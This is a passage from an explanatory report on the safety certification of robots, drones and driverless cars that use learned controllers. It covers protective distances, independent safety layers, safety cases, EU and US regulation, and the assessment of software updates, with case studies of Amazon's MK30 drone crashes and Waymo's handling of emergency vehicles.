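The robot's brakes, battery and frame still meet the assumptions, and engineers can certify them much as they would the bed. One established calculation shows what a designer can achieve this way without trusting the learned part.

### The protective distance

Many factory machines have a laser scanner that stops them when somebody comes too close. The scanner must respond early enough for the machine to stop before the person arrives:

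S = K·T + C

K is the person's approach speed and T the time from detection to standstill. C allows for the part of the body that gets past the edge of the scanned field before the scanner responds. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a stopping time of 0.5 seconds and an allowance of 0.85 metres, roughly an outstretched arm, the distance is

1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 m

The rule comes from ISO 13855, whose current edition is *Safety of machinery* (2024). *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the German equipment maker Pilz, gives the new formula as S = K·T + DDS + Z, where DDS replaces C and Z covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. Walking speed is still 1.6 m/s. But the 0.85 metres is the old edition's minimum for a person walking along a horizontal field, and the new edition uses flat-rate values for this case, according to Controls,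 Drives & Automation. A designer should therefore take the allowance from the current edition.

The 2024 edition also covers machines that drive towards the person. Pilz adds a term for how far the machine moves before it stops. Suppose the hospital robot, driving at 0.8 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. It travels 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28 metres before it stops, which raises the distance to 1.93 metres if the other values stay the same.

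This calculation holds whatever the learned controller does, provided the scanner and brakes work without it. K depends on how fast people walk, and engineers can measure T by stopping the machine ten times and using the longest result. Ten stops are enough for a brake because its stopping times vary little. If a learned controller had to detect the person and succeeded in ten out of ten tries, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 26% of people.

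### What the distance leaves out

The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, as well as people under 14 and hazards from emissions such as noise and radiation. An emergency team running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in half a second, so a distance of 0.8 metres, based on walking speed, would be 0.7 metres too short.

The formula also assumes that the danger ends when the machine stops. Suppose a fire alarm sounds while the robot is crossing a fire doorway, and a nurse steps in front of it. The scanner detects her and the robot stops in time, but it now keeps the door from closing, so smoke spreads into the next ward even though every term in the formula was correct.

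A generous distance can even make blocking more frequent. In the 2.4-metre corridor, the 0.7-metre-wide robot leaves at most 1.7 metres beside it, so everyone who passes comes closer than 1.93 metres. If the field reached that far on all sides, the robot would stop for each of them. Designers can keep the field narrow at the sides and shorten it at low speed, but they will only know to do this if they consider the corridor.

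### A simple layer that overrules the controller

The scanner is a basic example of an independent safety layer. The learned controller chooses a movement, and a small separate program with its own sensors blocks any movement that breaks a fixed rule. Lui Sha described the general principle, in which a simple controller takes over before a complex one can do damage, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

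With a separate safety layer, an assessor has to check a scanner and perhaps a few hundred lines of logic instead of a network with millions of parameters. Suppose the learned controller drives the robot at somebody once in 1,000 hours, and the safety layer fails to respond in one of 10,000 such cases. The robot then hits someone once in ten million hours on average, as long as the two failures have separate causes. The maker can also retrain the controller without changing the safety layer.

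This works only if there is a rule simple enough to check and an action that is safe whenever the rule applies. Stopping is usually safe for a factory arm, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and automatic braking put the bus in Gothenburg in the way of a tram. A layer can also slow the robot or change its path. ISO includes this as speed and separation control, which still considers only the distance to people.

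A simple rule can cover some side effects. For the fire door, the layer could let the robot enter the doorway only if there is enough clear floor beyond it, which is the rule drivers follow at junctions they must not block. If the robot is 1 metre long and the doorway 0.4 metres deep, the robot is in the doorway for 1.75 seconds. If someone steps into its path once a minute on average, this will happen while it is in the doorway in about 3% of crossings. The layer could then make the robot back out once the way behind it is clear.

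No comparably simple rule can detect an ambulance that needs to get past. A layer that did so would probably need cameras, microphones and a learned detector of its own, and the assessor would then have to certify a second network.

### Safety cases

A safety case can cover ambulances because it isn't limited to what a simple program can detect. Three documents guide developers who write one. UL 4600, first published by the American standards organisation UL in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark. ISO 21448 (2022), which covers functional insufficiencies in road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers then try to shrink both hazardous groups. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the AI components of road vehicles, including their training data.

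For the hospital robot, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An emergency team always has 1.9 metres clear | Runs with a bed, including runs with the warning message blocked and a trolley in the alcove |
| The robot doesn't disturb patient monitors | Trials beside every type of monitor on the wards |
| Patients can sleep | Sound measurements at the bedside at night, with all the robots working |

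A developer can include bedside noise or trolleys even if no existing test standard mentions them. An outsider can also challenge each claim separately, for instance by asking what happens when the hospital buys a new monitor.

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the product's maker writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Waymo could similarly have argued that its dark-signal checks were adequate because they had worked well in smaller outages.

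UL 4600 requires an independent assessment and calls for developers to keep measuring whether their assumptions hold once the product is in service. Both help, although an assessor depends heavily on what the developer discloses and can't easily notice a claim the developer left out.

### Koopman's earthquake

In response to the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, told Reuters that regulators would be neglecting their duty if they didn't require some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

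An earthquake could cut the mobile network, block roads and knock out traffic lights while far more people than usual call for ambulances. No company can stage an earthquake, so it has to make its case with an argument whose figures others can check. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis lose contact at once and 95% of them reach the kerb without help, while the other 50 stop in traffic lanes. If 20 crews each need half an hour per car, they will take 90 minutes to clear them all.

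The city can then decide whether 75 minutes is acceptable. An assessor can check the 95% figure by cutting the connection to cars in varied traffic, and can ask how the crews would get through if the cars themselves block the way. Tests of individual cars would provide only the 95% figure.

A company might object that human drivers also abandon cars in disasters, and that regulators who demand proof for earthquakes could go on to demand it for floods, riots and anything else. The comparison with human drivers is partly fair, but no human driver controls 1,000 cars or can prepare them all with one update. A regulator could limit the demand to disasters for which the city already has an emergency plan.

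### Performance tests

Authorities can also measure what the machine does instead of assessing the argument. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it also calls competency standards and expects to become one or more federal vehicle safety standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that, by law, the requirements must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be objective. The test procedures must also be objective and let a manufacturer make sure that its vehicle complies. NHTSA has a three-year, $5 million partnership for this work with a consortium linked to SAE, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

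Anyone with a test track can run a good test of this kind and get the same result, without having to understand the software or trust its maker. This is especially valuable in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks them afterwards.

A manufacturer can train its software for a fixed test, as a mower's maker could with a standard hedgehog dummy. Drawing the test scenes at random from published ranges of conditions makes this harder, but then luck affects the result. Suppose a vehicle must complete 100 random scenes without an error. A vehicle that fails in 3% of scenes has only a 5% chance of passing, but a much better one that fails in 0.5% would still be rejected 39% of the time, so its manufacturer couldn't ensure that it passed. With 1,000 scenes and 15 permitted errors, the test would misjudge either vehicle less than once in 400 attempts, but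 it would cost ten times as much.

In explaining its new approach to exemptions, NHTSA says that fixed conditions suit automated driving poorly because a small, slow, local service can grow into one with entirely different capabilities. A fixed set of tests will have the same problem.

Performance requirements can cover a whole fleet as well as a single car. Holland & Knight describes a bill, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, that would let authorities order driverless vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, with two minutes to comply. A tester could send such an order to an entire fleet and count the cars still driving into the area after two minutes. The bill, still a proposal as of July 2026, would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles must support emergency crews.

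### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse and hospital robots, but not cars, aircraft or household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical or radio rules, as most robot vacuum cleaners do.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If such a component is part of a larger machine, this requirement covers only that component.

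For the hospital robot, this means that an outside body has to assess a learned program that detects people and triggers the stop, because the program performs a safety function. If a conventional scanner does this instead and the learned controller only steers, the controller probably doesn't need that assessment, even though it determines whether the robot waits in a fire doorway. Adding an independent safety layer may therefore reduce outside scrutiny of everything the layer doesn't handle.

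It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. On this reading, most machine-learning safety components would need outside assessment. The regulation's text partly supports a narrower reading. It requires makers to assess hazards that may arise later from a machine's "intended evolution", a phrase that fits a machine that keeps changing better than one with a frozen model.

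Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. They must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the maker or operator must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. These requirements help contain a robot, but it can still block a corridor while staying within its movement space.

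This EU law defines a hazard as a "potential source of injury or damage to health". Its requirements on radiation protect people from the machine and the machine from outside radiation. The instructions must also give information about radiation if it could harm people with medical implants such as pacemakers. The requirements don't protect other people's equipment, such as the monitor beside a patient's bed. EU law covers that in separate rules on electromagnetic compatibility.

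Makers also have to assess interactions between machines that work together as one installation, such as a coordinated warehouse fleet. A delivery robot and a hospital's existing fire door are not such an installation, but the maker may still have to consider the door, because smoke injures people and a fire is a foreseeable abnormal situation. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. These general clauses give a careful assessor grounds to ask about fire doors, but they don't require a test with one.

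### The AI Act's revised dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many safety components. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products and to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses. It also moved machinery to a group of products, including cars and aircraft, to which the requirements don't apply directly.

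According to the French body EUROGIP, manufacturers in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before that date, manufacturers can sell robots under the Machinery Regulation without the added requirements.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component is wider than the Machinery Regulation's definition of a hazard, because it includes danger to property. But a component that isn't meant to reduce risks counts as a safety component only if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. A controller that blocks an ambulance while working as designed has arguably neither failed nor malfunctioned. The term "functional insufficiency" describes this kind of case.

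The European Union also added a rule that a product's AI doesn't become high-risk just because the product needs an outside assessment for radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference that doesn't affect health and safety. This is sensible for a robot that disturbs a radio programme, but the same emission might disturb a heart monitor, and a maker who doesn't know what equipment is nearby can't tell which it will disturb.

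The additions to the Machinery Regulation could bring more protection after sale, because they have to reflect the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, these include serious harm to property and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A 40-minute ambulance delay would probably count only if it led to the patient's death or serious harm to their health.

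### Factory robots and humanoids

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. It limits how hard a robot may press or strike different parts of the body. The standard covers the safety of people in industrial workplaces, not in homes or public places. It doesn't require makers to assess how a robot affects a neighbour's radio link or an ambulance route.

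When an ordinary robot arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid robot falls over. If a 47-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 0.75 metres, the fall releases about 350 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 5 metres. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

Such a standard needs to define a safe stop differently, for example by having the robot crouch before it switches off. Crouching takes time and floor space. There may be room for it beside a workbench, but in a hospital corridor a crouching robot is another obstacle.

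### The UN rules on automated driving

The driving rules adopted at the United Nations on 24 June 2026, a UN regulation and a parallel global technical regulation, rely on a safety case more than the other rules described here. According to NHTSA's summary, the draft technical regulation requires a valid safety case and covers how the vehicle drives and interacts with its users, as well as the safety management, testing and monitoring mentioned earlier.

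An authority can use the driving requirements to test how a car responds to an ambulance, since responding to other traffic is part of driving. A test of one car's driving would not reveal a backlog in the assistance centre, so the authority would have to look for that problem in the safety management system or the safety case. It would find it there only if someone had asked what happens when many cars need help at the same time. Neither set of requirements specifically covers other people's equipment, though Regulation No 10 separately limits a vehicle's radio noise.

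The United States voted in favour, along with China, Japan and Europe. A global technical regulation still has to go through each country's lawmaking, which may be difficult in the United States. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, but whether a safety case is "valid" is a matter of judgement. NHTSA could require a maker to have a safety case, but would find it harder to write a repeatable test of whether the argument is sound.

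### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Aviation authorities have been more cautious about how much they let learned software decide. In 2024 the European aviation agency EASA published guidance for machine learning that assists a human crew or works with one, but not for systems that act without human oversight. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will work, show that the training data represent them, and check that the finished software behaves like the trained model. The guidance assumes that the model no longer learns in operation.

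In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications. The European Union has since amended its aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules on AI safety components. Existing aviation authorities keep their role.

This approach restores two of the assumptions behind certifying the hospital bed, a fixed design and a known range of conditions. It is less useful for drone deliveries to gardens, where the conditions are hard to list and no pilot is on board. For riskier drone flights, European authorities use a method called SORA, which rates the danger on the ground by the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Flying over a fibre-optic cable that serves a whole street doesn't change the rating.

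## Software changes after approval

Driverless cars, drones and delivery robots receive new software over the air, and every update changes the product that an authority or the maker's own engineers approved. EASA's guidance covers models that no longer learn in operation, but a maker can still replace one a month after approval.

### Side effects without new hardware

Waymo's cars used to wait at stop signs until everyone else had gone. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes how they began to bend traffic laws and yield less readily to drivers and pedestrians. A more assertive car probably holds up traffic less, but a driver who has learned that these cars always yield may pull out in front of one that no longer does.

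Retraining can have a similar effect on perception. If developers teach the hospital robot to stop less often for curtains, it may also detect a patient behind a curtain later than before.

An update can change a machine's radio signals without making them stronger. Suppose twelve hospital robots each send a 2-millisecond position message once a second, without checking whether the channel is free. About 4% of messages then overlap with another robot's. If an update makes the robots send ten messages a second, the share rises to 36%. Each robot's signal is no stronger than before, so a laboratory measurement of one robot's peak field would not detect the change.

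Engineers may also remove a check because it seems redundant. Suppose the robot's software checks the position it calculates from camera images against how far its wheels have turned. The camera-based position is usually right, so the team removes the check. Later, reflections on a polished floor shift that position by half a metre, and the robot parks with its rear in a fire doorway.

### Change-impact analysis

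Before releasing an update, a team can use change-impact analysis to trace each change to the hazards and tests it affects. They first list the functions that will behave differently, including unedited ones that use an edited function's output. They look up each function in the hazard analysis, then reopen every test whose result depended on the old behaviour.

Suppose an update makes the hospital robot park more gently. It scrapes the wall less often, so it would do better on a parking test, but manoeuvring into an alcove now takes 6 seconds instead of 4. At 0.8 m/s, the robot needs 10/0.8 + 6 = 18.5 seconds to clear the corridor if the alcove is 10 metres away. An emergency team running at 3 m/s covers 55.5 metres in that time. If the alcove lies towards the team, the robot must receive the call while they are at least 65.5 metres away, but the approved design guaranteed only 60.

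For an update with four changes, the analysis might look like this:

| Change | What else it affects | Hazard to reopen | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler parking | Time needed to clear the corridor | Emergency team has less than 1.9 m | Runs with a bed, with the call arriving at 60 m |
| Detector retrained on curtains | Every stop and change of speed | Robot hits a patient who steps out | Dummy behind a curtain, in several kinds of light |
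| Ten position messages a second | Lift calls and emergency warnings on the same channel | Warning arrives late; a monitor picks up overlapping signals | Twelve robots sending at once beside a monitor |
| No comparison with the wheels | Parking and doorways | Robot keeps a fire door from closing | Doorway runs on a polished floor |

The team can keep the old brake test if the update does not change the brakes, the weight or the top speed. The team should record this reason, because a later update may change the top speed.

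People outside the company also depend on how a machine behaves. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that San Antonio's police and firefighters have received training and quick-reference guidance on dealing with unresponsive driverless cars and redirecting driverless cars away from emergencies. An update that changes how the cars respond can make that guidance wrong, so the maker's list should include it.

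### Why retraining is harder to contain

In ordinary code, an engineer who changes the parking speed can search for every function that uses it. Retraining usually changes a large share of a neural network's parameters, so any of its outputs may shift. One network often detects people, doors and free floor, and extra training on curtains can make it worse at detecting doors.

A software update can introduce new errors even when it improves the average score. Suppose the old detector in a hospital machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 test scenes and the new one makes 6. If only two of those six are old errors, the update has introduced four new ones. If all four involve people beside infusion stands, the hospital has a new hazard. Sijie Yan and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in 2021 and called such errors negative flips.

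The team can run the old and new versions of the software on the same library of recorded scenes and look only at the scenes where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of 100,000 images, someone has to check 500. This finds changes nobody predicted, but only in the kinds of scene the library contains. It also doesn't show what the robot would have done next, or how people would have reacted.

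If the robot has an independent safety layer, the team may be able to reuse its evidence on collisions after a software change. The team still has to reassess the hazards that the layer doesn't cover, such as blocked corridors.

### The MK30 crashes at Pendleton

An altitude error after a software update shut down the motors of two delivery drones in the air at Amazon's test range in Pendleton. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to its landing pad, cut power to its six propellers at a height of 66 metres and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres, according to the Bloomberg report *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025). Nobody was hurt. Without air resistance, an object falling from 66 metres reaches about 130 km/h.

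The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power, according to the record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones had falsely detected a landing, DroneDJ (2025) reports.

The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents and reported that light rain fell that morning and that the update had made rain more likely to disrupt the lidar sensors, which measure the distance to the ground. Flying later reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there had been no rain in the area that day. The probable cause mentions neither lidar nor rain, so the trigger for the crashes remains uncertain, although the software's part in them is well established.

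Bloomberg's claim about missing backup sensors comes from three unnamed people familiar with the drones. The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. One of the three people said the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a wrong lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors, because both switches would still have been extended.

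Amazon's spokeswoman Kate Kudrna called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the accidents. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and regulators had reviewed and validated the design. She is right that nobody can be sure how a different drone would have behaved, and the NTSB's probable cause doesn't mention the switches. But if the sources describe the old rule correctly, removing the switches made every later change to the lidar software more dangerous. An analyst could have found this by tracing the altitude reading to the functions that use it, including the one that stops the motors.

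Software can also check whether a change in altitude readings is physically possible. A drone that loses power at 66 metres takes at least 3.7 seconds to fall, so a reading that drops from 66 metres to zero within one second must be wrong. This check would miss an error that builds up slowly. Kudrna said Amazon later used several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, but declined to explain how.

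According to Flying, Amazon was testing a software upgrade on the drones, so the test range revealed the fault away from customers' homes. Amazon kept delivering until 17 January 2025, when it paused to make software changes that needed FAA approval. The company told GeekWire that the December crashes were "not the primary reason". It later cited dust in Arizona, which could also distort altitude readings. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March.

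### Claims that Waymo's cars have become worse

In 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA that Waymo's handling of emergencies had worsened after improving. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, described "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon", according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Jalopnik took the quotation from a Wired report on a private meeting and mistakenly placed the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so the article isn't reliable on details.

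The Austin shooting of 1 March produced the most specific complaints. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that one Waymo stopped sideways across a road during a U-turn with an ambulance behind it, and a police officer had to drive it away. Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, told The Austin Chronicle that crews had tried for several minutes to direct Waymo cars with hand signals while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after someone contacted remote assistance. City officials said this blockage did not affect patient care.

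Waymo responded more to the complaint about the work its cars cause than to the claim that they have become worse. After Carroll complained that emergency crews were becoming "default roadside assistance", the company said that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars, but that it did not want them doing so to become the default. It had also trained 1,000 first responders in San Francisco through an online programme, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

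The public figures can't show whether Waymo's driving has changed. By March 2026 Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo since July 2024, and it classed 58 of them (33.7%) as safety issues. The total can only rise, and Waymo opened its Austin service to the public during that period, so complaints would have increased even if the cars drove exactly as before. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page warns that nobody has validated the reports and that they include only what people told the city. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch count of at least six emergencies through March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo, but gives no comparable count for an earlier period.

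Carroll may still be right. If cars that used to pull over began stopping in the lane, emergency crews would notice long before anyone had enough data to prove it. The cause could be a software update, such as the more assertive driving style or the changes Waymo made after the blackout, but it could also be slower remote staff or more cars. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the software version and the number of encounters with emergency vehicles.

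### Comparing two versions

Comparing an old and a new version takes more runs than most people expect. If they fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, so comparing two equally good versions gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To tell a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 23,500 runs of each version. The worse version would then fail about 47 times and the better one 23 or 24 times.

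With 2,000 runs of each version, a doubled failure rate would mean an average of four failures instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. Such a trial would usually miss the doubling, so a team that reports "no significant difference" has shown very little.

The claim about Waymo is easier to test because the failures are more common. If the old version blocks 4% of the emergency vehicles it encounters and the new one blocks 8%, the formula requires about 550 encounters for each version. A fleet with 50 such encounters a month would need 11 months per version, and the company would probably have updated the software again by then.

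Road testing is impractical for comparing how often two software versions cause very rare harm. By the rule of three, showing that a single version's rate is below 1 in 10 million crossings takes 30 million crossings. Distinguishing a rate of 2 in 10 million from 1 in 10 million takes 235 million crossings with each version, which would take Starship's whole fleet more than six years per version.

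Simulation can reduce the number of scenes needed to detect a change in failure rate, because testers can run both versions on the same scenes. If the new version fails wherever the old one did, plus in one further scene per 1,000, about 8,000 shared scenes give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Sharing scenes does not reduce the number needed if the two versions fail in unrelated scenes.

### Three sets of rules for updates

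Regulators differ in how much a maker can change without returning to them:

| Rules | What the maker can change without new approval | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 156, for vehicles | Software that leaves approved systems and their test results unaffected | A change that affects a vehicle's type approval |
| The FDA's predetermined change control plans, for medical devices | Changes described in a plan that the FDA has already authorised | A significant change outside the plan, or a new intended use |
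| US rules for software-defined radios | Software that keeps the radio within its approved parameters | A frequency range, type of modulation or maximum power outside those parameters |

Regulation 156 took effect in 2021. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing updates. For each update, it must record which other systems depend on the changed one, whether the update adds or alters functions, and whether old test results still apply. The law therefore requires a change-impact analysis, but the manufacturer carries it out and makes the initial decision about whether to involve the authority.

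This regulation covers effects on surroundings mainly when another vehicle rule already does. For example, an update that increases radio noise could fall under Regulation No 10. A horn feature like Waymo's would go on the list of new functions, but probably nobody would have to consider its effect on the neighbours of a parking lot. The regulation doesn't govern Waymo's American fleet, which can receive updates without prior federal approval.

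The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker include a plan for future changes in its application for a device. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests for each, and their risks, including how the changes interact. The maker of a wheelchair that steers itself could commit to releasing a retrained door detector under the plan only if it finds at least 99% of the doors in a fixed test.

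The FDA's approach requires the maker to set its pass mark before it knows the results, which neither of the other two sets of rules requires in this form. But US law judges a device's safety with respect to the people it is meant for. A maker can include people in the corridor in its risk assessment, and a careful reviewer may ask about them, but a blocked corridor doesn't by itself trigger a new review. A robot that only carries linen is probably not a medical device.

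Radio rules exist to protect other people's equipment. When new software takes a software-defined radio outside its approved parameters, the maker must send test results to the Federal Communications Commission, and may not load the software until the commission accepts the change. In the European Union, makers who change the design of their radio equipment must ensure it still meets the requirements on interference and electromagnetic compatibility, and in most cases they check this themselves. EU law can also require types of equipment selected by the European Commission to accept only software that has been shown to comply when used with that equipment.

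These rules work well when a transmitter becomes too strong or transmits in another band, because a laboratory can measure both on one device. They do much less to limit how many devices transmit at the same time. The twelve hospital robots could send ten times as many messages at the same power and frequency, and under the American rules their maker would probably not have to report the change.
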